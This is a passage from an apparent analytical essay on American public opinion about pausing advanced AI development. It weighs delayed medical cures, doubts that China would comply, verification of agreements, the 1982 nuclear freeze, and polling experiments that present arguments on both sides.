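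The Future of Life Institute found that nearly three quarters of adults wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Drug testing delays cures too, and the experiment by Forrest and colleagues showed that people will wait for stronger evidence about a cancer drug. An AI pause may be harder to accept, because it would delay drugs to make a different technology safe, not to gather evidence about the drugs themselves.

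*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a ranking of fears in which AI came out ahead of a loved one becoming seriously ill. This doesn't mean people would accept a relative's illness to be rid of AI, because they can be more afraid of something that is in the news every day than of something they would do almost anything to prevent.

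*Particip-AI* (2024) asked members of the public about this loss directly. They proposed uses for AI, then described the harm each could do and the harm of not developing it. One person proposed using AI to solve medical problems. If it went wrong, they wrote, "More people would get sick or die". If nobody developed it, "New technology would not be used to help man kind." The second answer doesn't mention patients dying for lack of a treatment. One example proves little, but it shows how a person can believe in medical AI and still think of its absence as a missed opportunity rather than as deaths.

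*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) describes a questionnaire that asks which groups would be harmed most by "banning or not developing" a particular use. A pollster could ask this question before asking whether people support a pause. If support then fell, it would suggest that people hadn't been considering patients waiting for cures.

### Why a cure might outweigh a pay rise

The prospect of delayed cures probably reduces support for AI slowdowns more than the prospect of lost income does. A family can adjust to a smaller pay rise, but nothing can compensate someone who dies waiting for a cure. A cure also clearly benefits the patient, while companies may keep the profits from higher productivity. And most people know someone with a disease that medicine can't yet treat. KFF's poll on Medicare for All is consistent with this, since hearing about medical delays reduced support more than hearing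 about higher taxes did.

The economist Charles Jones gives a more exact reason in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. His answer depends heavily on whether AI makes people richer or makes them live longer.

Jones starts by valuing a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year, based on estimates of how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would value an extra year at about $240,000.

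He then needs to know how much good extra consumption does. Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3 it adds a quarter as much. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the value of a year of life at consumption *c* is

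u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Under this formula, a year of life is worth 7 − 1 = 6 today. It would be worth 6.5 if consumption doubled and 7 if consumption became infinite. Even limitless wealth could therefore improve a year of life by only a sixth, so it would be foolish to take a large risk of losing all 6 to gain at most 1.

In Jones's first example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year that people keep using it. They can stop at any time and keep the wealth they have. Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as 10% of a year's consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing a year of life, and the same comparison holds for every later year. They should therefore stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. The ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use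 for extra money.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years before stopping | Consumption by then, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A small change in γ reduces the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in fifty. Economists often use values around 2, at which the prospect of greater wealth justifies very little extinction risk.

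Longer life changes the result. The next table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting if society faces the whole risk at once, when it decides whether to build advanced AI. The table assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without advanced AI and that 1% of people die each year, and it discounts the future by a further 1% a year.

| What AI provides | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
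| 10% growth | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Infinite consumption at once | any risk short of certainty | 7% | 3% |
| 10% growth, and half as many deaths each year | 59% | 29% | 27% |

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The second hundred years are about as good as the first, so they don't lose value the way extra wealth does. The gamble also risks years of life to gain more years of life, so people who didn't discount the future at all would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double their lifespans.

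The last row, where the largest acceptable risk is more than one in four, assumes that AI halves deaths from every cause. A campaigner could use it to argue that cures justify that much risk, but the cures a campaign would mention are for particular diseases. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If AI eliminated it and changed nothing else, the death rate in this calculation would fall from 1% to 0.8%, and the largest acceptable risk would be about 10%.

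The table also compares having advanced AI with never having it, so it applies to a ban, not a pause. After a pause, people would still get the longer lives, but later. In the case where AI halves the death rate, and leaving aside its effect on growth, a ten-year pause that made AI completely safe would be worth the wait if the risk of going ahead immediately was above about 4.5%. If the ten years only halved the risk, the threshold would be about 8%. For a one-year pause that removed the risk, it would be about 0.5%.

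Someone who accepted all of Jones's reasoning could therefore oppose a ban because it would prevent cures, and still support a pause, which would delay them. A poll question that mentioned cures without saying whether people would lose them or wait for them would mix up two very different sacrifices.

### Bostrom's case against waiting long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to bring the dangers of superintelligence to public attention, so his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is awkward for supporters of a long pause. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. The condition in his analogy is ageing, which affects everyone.

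He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let them keep the low death rate of a healthy young adult. They could then expect to live for about 1,400 years. Going ahead gives them a longer expected life than never doing so whenever

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of death below about 97%.

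That number, like Jones's table, is based on comparing superintelligence with never having it. When Bostrom considers timing, he accounts for safety research that can reduce the risk during a delay, and the results are more moderate. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

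On his view, the harm from waiting is easy to estimate. Around 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, and each of them would miss the longer life. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for existing people if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.75% in relative terms, for example from 80% to just over 80.6%. That could be easy to achieve early in a pause, when researchers might find many problems. It would become harder as they learned less each year.

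The most important reply is that future people matter too, and extinction would prevent every later generation from living. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself calculated that if all those possible lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that speed matters much more if only existing people count. The two papers are therefore consistent, and they show that whether a delay is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whose lives are counted.

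Most voters probably don't hold either view in its pure form. They care more about their grandchildren than about people a million years from now, and concern for even two or three later generations makes extinction much worse than it is in Bostrom's calculation.

The average of 40 years also combines old and young people, whose interests conflict. An American aged 80 has less than an even chance of living through a ten-year pause. A ten-year-old is almost certain to live through it, so the child has very little to lose from waiting and far more to lose from a catastrophe. But this kind of self-interest doesn't seem to be shaping opinion so far. In YouGov's May poll, people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast, even though they are less likely to live long enough to benefit after a pause and are the most hopeful about medical research. They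 may not have heard Bostrom's argument, or may not believe in 1,400-year lives.

### Whether a halt would spare medical AI

Supporters of a pause also have a simpler answer to the warning about cures. They say a halt on superintelligence would not restrict medical AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and it asks to prohibit only superintelligence.

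The best example for supporters of a ban on superintelligence is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. It can't write software, make plans or persuade anyone. Such a ban wouldn't need to cover AlphaFold or a program that looks for tumours on scans.

This answer also fits what the public seems to like about AI. The Institute for Family Studies asked voters about statements by prominent people. Voters were split on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Sam Altman's promise of faster scientific progress was much more popular, and the institute concluded that Americans are "potentially excited about [AI's] limited, scientific uses".

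How much medical benefit the exemption would preserve depends on the policy. It works well for a narrow ban on superintelligence, but a pause on all "powerful AI systems", the phrase in Quinnipiac's question, could stop new versions of the general-purpose models that scientists use to read papers, write code and suggest experiments. The Future of Life Institute's survey covered expert-level AI as well as superhuman AI, and expert-level systems would presumably be very useful in a laboratory. If a government enforced a pause by limiting access to computer chips, medical researchers might need special permission to train their own large models.

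A pause would delay any benefits that only superintelligence could provide, whatever exemptions it included. Bostrom's 1,400 years and Jones's halved death rate are both guesses about what very advanced AI might achieve, and specialised tools might never come close. Supporters of a pause can fairly say that it would protect today's medical AI and much of its future progress, but to claim that it would sacrifice no medical benefits, they would also have to think that superintelligence has nothing to add.

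The dispute is partly about how fast AI could deliver cures. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to reach patients, and much of that time is spent on trials in people, where researchers have to wait to see whether patients live longer. Better AI could suggest more promising drugs, so fewer trials would be wasted, but a five-year follow-up would still take five years. The first losses from a short pause would therefore be far off, though the drugs it delayed would still reach patients later than they otherwise would have.

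### What pollsters could tell respondents

No pause question with published wording seems to tell respondents that medical AI would continue. Verasight asked about "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" and left people to work out what that excluded. Someone who thinks of AI as one technology could reasonably assume that a pause would stop the search for new medicines, and oppose the pause for that reason. Support might then be higher if pollsters explained that medical AI would be exempt. But most people may not think about medicine when they answer, and mentioning the exemption could then make them think of a loss they had not considered.

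A split-sample experiment could measure both effects. All four groups would answer the same question about a pause on developing superintelligence, with different information before it:

- The first group would hear nothing more.
- The second would hear: "Opponents say this would delay cures for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's."
- The third would hear: "Specialised AI for medical research would continue."
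- The fourth would hear both sentences.

If support were lower in the second group than in the first, but recovered in the fourth, that would indicate that people care about cures and believe the exemption. If support stayed low in the fourth group, people might doubt the exemption, or think that superintelligence would find cures that specialised AI couldn't. A follow-up question could distinguish between these explanations. With a design effect like Annenberg's, each group would need about 1,200 people for a margin of error of five percentage points on the difference between any two groups, so the experiment would need nearly 5,000 people.

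The pollster would also have to describe a policy that made the third sentence true. Telling people that medical research would continue under a pause on all powerful AI would produce a reassuring result, but the result would be about a law that nobody had proposed.

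## When people doubt that a halt can be enforced

Someone who would gladly wait longer for a new medicine might still oppose a pause because they think it would fail. They may doubt that their own government would adopt one, expect rival countries, especially China, to keep developing AI, or think that a country could break an agreement without anyone noticing.

Different doubts about a pause should affect support differently. Someone who thinks Congress will never pass one can still want it, since they lose nothing if it never becomes law. Expecting China to ignore a pause is a better reason to oppose one, because the United States would give up some of AI's benefits while the danger from Chinese laboratories remained. If nobody could detect cheating, even a signed agreement with China would do little to reassure someone who distrusts its government.

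### Whether Washington would act

In May 2026, CBS News asked 2,064 adults whether U.S. government policy would make sure people use AI "in appropriate ways". Sixty-seven per cent said it probably or certainly would not, and only 6% were certain it would. The question covers much more than a pause, so some people may have been thinking of faked videos or cheating at school. Still, people who don't expect the government to ensure appropriate use are unlikely to expect it to halt AI work at some of the country's richest companies.

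*To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports similar doubt in a Fox News poll from early 2026, in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology". Yet most people want it to try. In March, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In another Fox poll in May, 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address the issue (Balara, 2026). If confidence didn't change between the two Fox polls, at least 40% of voters doubted that the government could regulate AI properly but still thought the issue urgent for it to address.

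Democrats express more doubt than Republicans about government policy on AI, and also more desire for restraint. In the CBS poll, 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. Democrats were also 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Party loyalty probably explains much of this, because the government was Donald Trump's. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76% said they put safety ahead of innovation, but only 13% thought Trump did. Among Republicans, the figures were 73% and 28%.

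A new president might not remove the doubt, since Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. But so far people seem more frustrated than ready to give up on regulation. The doubt could reduce support for a pause if people began to worry that the government would run one badly. The phrase "government oversight" probably put off some cautious people in the Demand Progress poll, and a pause would need a lot of oversight.

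### Wanting a pause but expecting AI to advance

Many people expect superhuman AI to be developed whether or not they want it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the detailed results of a survey the firm conducted for the Future of Life Institute. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, 23% expected something to prevent it, and the rest weren't sure. The 23% includes people who thought technical limits would prevent it, so fewer than 23% expected a government to stop it.

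Since 64% of the same sample backed an immediate pause, at least 31% both wanted a pause and expected superhuman AI, which is nearly half of everyone who expected it.

People can support a pause and still expect superhuman AI to be built, just as they often vote for a candidate they expect to lose. They may also have different times in mind. Someone could want a pause this year and expect superhuman AI in 2050, perhaps after researchers have shown that it is safe. Even the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind expressed similar views at the World Economic Forum in 2026. Both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

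If a sense of inevitability made people give up on restraint, support for restraint should be lower among those who think superhuman AI is coming. The survey showed the opposite when Bryson Gillette sorted people by how accurately they could say what AI can already do.

| Knowledge of AI's current abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Want it never developed, or only once proven safe |
|---|---|---|
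| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

The groups that most expected superhuman AI also most wanted to hold it back. This makes sense, because people who think superhuman AI is impossible have little reason to want to stop it. But this is a comparison between groups, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways that explain both views. Believing that superhuman AI is inevitable could also matter politically without changing poll answers, if it discourages people from campaigning against it.

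### Whether China would keep an agreement

Doubts about China seem to have a larger effect, but most of the evidence comes from one poll. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports an online survey of 2,000 registered voters from 11 to 14 May 2024. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates conducted it with Gingrich360, the company of Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. It used a re-ask design, with two questions about China apparently placed between the first and second askings:

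1. Voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". Sixty-six per cent chose limits and 19% chose speed.
2. They read that slowing AI in the United States could make China and the Chinese Communist Party the world leader, and said which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three per cent chose Chinese leadership and 36% chose rapid development at home.
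3. Asked how much they trusted the party to comply with possible international agreements limiting AI, 74% said they had no trust, 14% trusted it somewhat and 4% trusted it a great deal.
4. When the first question came round again, 50% chose limits and 33% chose speed.

Net support for limits therefore fell from 47 points to 17. The project says 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favour of rapid development, but that figure is only the net change.

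The results by generation suggest that distrust had something to do with the fall.

| Generation | No trust in China's ruling party to comply | Chose limits at first | Chose limits when asked again | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 89% | 73% | 52% | −21 |
| Generation X | 83% | 65% | 46% | −19 |
| Millennials | 65% | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Generation Z | 30% | 55% | 53% | −2 |

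Support for limits fell most in the generations that trusted China least, and it barely moved among the youngest voters. But the older generations were also more afraid of Chinese leadership in AI. In the oldest group, 49% thought a Chinese lead was a greater risk than rapid development at home, compared with 23% of Generation Z. Someone who fears a Chinese lead might turn against limits without considering whether China would keep an agreement. The poll can't separate that fear from doubt about enforcement, because every voter got both questions.

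The test was also one-sided, because voters heard why slowing down might be dangerous but heard no argument for slowing down. After two questions about China, some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted. Even so, half still wanted limits. In its summary, America's New Majority Project concludes that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development is "still a minority position".

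Support for caution looks firmer when polls ask people to choose between caution and staying ahead of rivals such as China. Balara reports that only two in ten of the 1,001 registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed from 3 to 7 April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, though the firm's public summary gives no percentages for this trade-off. More Republicans in that survey wanted regulation than opposed it.

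Neither poll shows that people would accept a halt that China ignored. The United States can develop AI carefully and still move quickly enough to compete, whatever China does. But a pause would stop its work on the most powerful systems altogether, so a rival that kept going could gain much more.

How much that would worry people depends on how much they care about leading. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at six or more. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43% thought leading was extremely or very important. Most of the difference probably comes from the scales, because another 34% told Pew it was somewhat important. People also consider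 leading a less important goal for the government than safety. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought competing with China was highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

A warning about losing the lead also assumes that the United States has one. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. People outside the United States seem to agree. In a survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries, most saw China as ahead on AI, though it trailed the United States on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). An American who believes China is ahead could find a joint halt attractive because it would stop China from pulling further away, but might find a halt by the United States alone especially foolish.

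The 74% figure is more than two years old, and relations have changed since. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and saw more hope for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. A channel for talking doesn't oblige China to do anything, so I doubt it has changed many minds.

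### The nuclear freeze of 1982

In the early 1980s, campaigners proposed a similar halt, calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports that 72% of Americans in a New York Times/CBS poll supported freezing both countries' arsenals at their present levels, but only 30% would support a freeze if it gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

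That is a fall of 42 points, more than any single drawback reduced support for Medicare for All in KFF's polling. It shows how much of the support depended on the freeze being even. The question didn't mention cheating, but undetected cheating would have given the Soviets that kind of advantage, so the 30% gives some idea of how many people would have wanted a freeze that the Soviets broke without being caught.

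The answers don't show how many people would have abandoned the freeze because they feared cheating. The question told people to suppose that the Soviets would gain an advantage, whereas a doubter only thinks this might happen. Someone who put the chance of a Soviet advantage at one in ten could reasonably support the freeze but oppose it if that advantage were certain.

The Texas Observer (May 1982) described the "nightmare scenario" of nuclear freeze opponents, in which the Soviets cheat and Americans wake up one day facing overwhelming new weapons. The magazine replied that American intelligence already had very detailed information about Soviet military production, and that the right method of checking would depend on the type of weapon and on whether the freeze covered its production, testing or deployment.

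That autumn, nine states and dozens of cities held votes on the freeze. About 18 million people took part and 60% voted in favour, according to Nukewatch, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Those voters were not a national sample, and campaigners may have found it easier to get the freeze onto the ballot where people already liked it. But the result was still much closer to 72% than to 30%, even though opponents had begun warning about cheating months earlier. Many voters must have either doubted that the Soviets would gain an advantage or decided that the freeze was worth the risk.

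This is more encouraging for supporters of an AI pause than the poll alone. Opponents can tell voters that a rival will cheat, but voters may not believe this, and supporters can respond.

### Whether anyone could detect cheating

A voter who distrusts China can still support an agreement if they think inspectors would catch a breach in time. Suppose a voter believes a halt would do as much good if both countries obeyed it as it would do harm if only the United States did. If nobody could detect cheating, they should support the agreement only if they think China is more likely than not to comply.

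Now suppose inspectors would catch four out of five breaches early enough for the United States to resume work without losing anything. Cheating would then do harm only a fifth of the time. If *p* is the chance that China complies, the agreement is worthwhile when

*p* > 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above about 17%. Good inspection therefore reduces the required chance of compliance from one in two to about one in six. It might also make China more likely to comply, because cheating pays less when someone is likely to notice.

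Detailed proposals exist for checking whether countries comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of calculations used to train an AI system and restrict dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other, and inspectors would check the training limit partly by tracking AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which both governments want to slow down or stop but each worries that the other will keep racing, so verification would let them do what they already want to do.

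The main difficulty in enforcing a halt is catching a breach soon enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to study how long each country would have to respond to a secret advance by the other. The less time they have, the more monitoring they need to deter cheating, and there is a limit to what they will pay for it. That time runs out faster when their capabilities are more alike. An agreement could therefore begin with adequate checks and later become impossible to sustain, so a voter could reasonably doubt that inspection would work for long.

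No published poll seems to ask whether people would support an AI pause if China joined, or if inspectors could check that everyone obeyed. Verasight asked about a pause that would last until stronger regulations were in place, but didn't mention other countries. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* describes a survey that asked about "a global ban" on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. A global ban would by definition include every country, so people could support it without believing that it would ever happen.

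Questions about other international agreements come closer to measuring this doubt. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2025) found that a bipartisan majority favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for safety standards shared with other countries, but its question mentioned foreign influence as well as adversaries continuing to develop AI, so the result can't isolate the fear that others would cheat.

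A survey could easily test this directly by randomly splitting respondents into four groups. The first would answer a plain question about a pause. The second would be asked to suppose that China had agreed to pause too, and the third would also be told that inspectors would have access to both countries' data centres. The fourth would be asked about a pause "even if China does not join". Comparing the groups would show how much an agreement reduces doubt, and how much inspection reduces it further.

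### Doubt compared with economic costs

Doubt that rivals would comply probably reduces support more than a general warning about growth does. Support for limits on AI fell by 16 points in the America's New Majority Project poll, while promised jobs and productivity had a 2.6-point effect in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the studies had different designs, and the poll's respondents answered two pointed questions about China before giving their second answer on limits.

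About 80% of voters chose caution in both Fox News polls, although only the December question mentioned China. If mentioning China were always more persuasive than mentioning lost progress, fewer people should have chosen caution in December. China may matter more when a pollster says outright that slowing down could put it in the lead, or asks people to consider whether it would keep its word.

Naming a specific price can reduce support about as much as doubt about China does. Support for a local data centre fell by 14 points when Politico's poll question included a $5 monthly increase in electricity bills. No pollster has tested a price like that for a pause, so it is too early to say that doubt about China matters more than economic costs in general. There is stronger evidence that doubt about China matters more than doubt about Washington, which hardly seems to reduce support.

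A verified agreement would probably win back some of the people who oppose a pause because of China. The freeze was popular as long as both sides would stop, and *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a halt that would leave each country better off than racing if both obeyed it. But people would have to believe the checks worked. In a May survey of 1,000 people by the conservative think tank American Compass (2026), 70% thought the Chinese Communist Party controlled both the country's private companies and its military. A promise from a Chinese AI company would reassure few of them, and inspectors who could visit only commercial data centres might not reassure many more.

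Inspection would also have to work in both directions, so Chinese or international inspectors would need access to American data centres. Some voters who like the idea of checking on China would dislike that. In the Fathom survey, support for international cooperation on AI fell by 13 points when it required the United States to cede control. An agreement strict enough to satisfy people who distrust China could therefore lose the support of some people who don't want foreigners to have a say over American technology.

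## When people hear arguments from both sides

In a campaign over an AI pause, voters would hear opponents warn about lost benefits and China, and supporters reply. If a majority supports a pause only because they haven't heard the case against it, support should shrink once they do. Pollsters began testing this in April 2023, soon after the first widely reported call for a pause.

### The first pause polls

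That call was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories in March 2023 to stop developing large AI systems for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the idea. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and didn't mention anyone who disagreed. Sixty-nine per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure.

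To see whether the one-sided wording had affected the answers, YouGov ran an experiment from 7 to 11 April. It randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question.

| What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| The letter, its signatories' fears and its critics | 60% | 20% | +40 |

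The critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society". When people also read this criticism, support for a pause was one point lower than when people read only about the letter. No other published experiment seems to come as close to showing what happens when a pause question names AI's economic benefits.

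Each version went to about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is at least seven points. The critics' arguments might have reduced support by as much as eight points, but a 19-point loss, like the one KFF found when it mentioned taxes, is very unlikely. The test also made a pause fairly easy to support, because people can't tell from the word "enormous" which benefits they would personally miss, and six months isn't long to wait.

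Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the same proposal and found less support. Fifty-one per cent were in favour, 25% were against, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. (It gives YouGov's range as 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against, which is a point higher in places than YouGov's article, probably because of rounding.) Rethink Priorities had changed several things at once:

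- It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, not more than 1,000, so that people would feel less pressure to agree.
- It gave a short opposing view from "other technology leaders".
- It let people answer that they were neutral, while YouGov offered only "not sure".
- It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole population thought. YouGov used its own panel.

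Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. But support barely changed when YouGov quoted critics in one version of its poll. Perhaps critics are more persuasive when they are also technology leaders, since people can no longer assume that everyone who understands AI wants a pause. The neutral option probably attracted some people who would otherwise have leaned towards a pause, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. Among people who took a side, 67% backed the pause in Rethink Priorities' poll, compared with 75% in YouGov's version with critics.

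YouGov's own polls give the best reason not to attribute the gap to any single change. YouGov asked about the letter twice in the same words, and support was 69% the first time and 61% about a week later. The second sample was much smaller and included only citizens, and people had answered different questions beforehand. If those differences and chance can produce an eight-point gap with identical wording, they could also produce much of the nine-point gap between YouGov's version with critics and Rethink Priorities' result.

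The AI Policy Institute asked about the pace of AI in a short and a longer version that same year. In both, 72% wanted slower development, but the share who wanted faster development was 8% in the short version and 15% in the longer one. The extra opponents presumably came from people who would otherwise not have taken a side. Opposition was also higher in Rethink Priorities' poll than in any of YouGov's. A campaign against a pause might therefore begin by winning over the undecided, and a politician could face many more voters opposed to a pause even if support stayed the same.

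### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, who read briefings and the strongest arguments on each side. One proposal was for the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban.

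Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing. Opponents argued that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and that enemies could gain an advantage if the United States and its allies restrained themselves. More people, between 74% and 81%, found the arguments in favour convincing. Supporters said that the weapons were too likely to get out of control and that nobody would truly know the risks until an army had used the weapons. After hearing both sides, 74% favoured the treaty, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

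Since 60% of the sample found an argument against the treaty convincing and 74% favoured the treaty, at least 34% must have done both. That is more than half of the people the argument convinced. They apparently accepted that the treaty had a real drawback but decided it was worth having anyway, which is what supporters of a pause hope voters would do.

The argument about enemies is also the main objection to a pause that China might ignore. When America's New Majority Project told voters only about the danger from China, support for limits on AI fell from 66% to 50%. The Maryland survey suggests that a majority can still support a proposal after hearing this objection if they also hear the other side, and if the proposal applies to every country and includes an agency to enforce it.

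However, the two policies have very different downsides. Banning a weapon doesn't affect anyone's pay or medical treatment. The argument about civilian casualties was the closest equivalent to the argument about delayed cures, but few Americans expect to be among those civilians. People can also object much more easily to a machine that kills without a human decision than to a program they use at work. A weapons treaty could leave those programs alone, but a pause would stop the development of more powerful ones.

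The programme asked for people's final view only after they had read the arguments, so the survey doesn't show how much the arguments changed support. Support was seven points higher, at 81%, when the programme ran a similar survey in March 2024. People read arguments then too, so the decline probably has more to do with events outside the survey than with reading the case against a treaty.

### Experiments with messages

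GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment that measured the effect of arguments. Everyone first read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read a short news article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that AI should be used for the good of all people.

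Afterwards, everyone rated two statements that each named a downside. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages. The articles mostly did little to change people's answers, but the warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

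The article about staying ahead of China had no clear effect, although it is the closest of the three to what opponents of a pause would say. This seems to conflict with the 16-point fall in the America's New Majority Project poll, but the article may not have added much because GovAI had told even the comparison group about the arms race. The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when fewer people had reason to care who led in AI.

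GovAI's results also show that people held these views loosely. Cooperating with China conflicts with building more military AI, yet support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). People who haven't noticed this conflict may change their minds when a campaign points it out, and it isn't obvious which goal they would give up.

More recent experiments suggest that hearing about AI's benefits can reduce support for restraint. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidising technology that uses AI. This fits the small effect that Battiston and colleagues found when they told people that AI would bring jobs and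 productivity.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a similar pattern in answers to questions about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. The hopeful text may have raised support, the frightening one may have lowered it, or both, so the comparison doesn't show how much opponents of a ban would gain by talking only about progress. Adding pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference.

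Warnings can also change opinions within an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. For example, the answers about society were more than 100,000 times as likely if the readers' views had changed as if they hadn't.

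However, the results didn't clearly show whether people had become more worried about losing control of AI, the fear behind most proposals for a pause. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who did badly on a reading test, but few voters study campaign material carefully enough to pass such a test.

### Who speaks last

Neither the frightening articles nor the hopeful messages included a reply from the other side. Two smaller studies did include replies, and their results seem to contradict each other.

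In 2024, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, showed Americans arguments that AI is dangerous. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the danger. This is weak evidence that polls don't inflate support by much when they mention experts or technology leaders who want a pause. In a later round, people also saw counterarguments. According to a comment on AI Impacts, these "dramatically" reversed the effect, leaving people less worried than before they had read anything.

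*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that people's average estimate of the danger from AI rose from about 51% to 57% after an event at Harvard University, even though the host had raised counterarguments to the speaker's warning about human extinction. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

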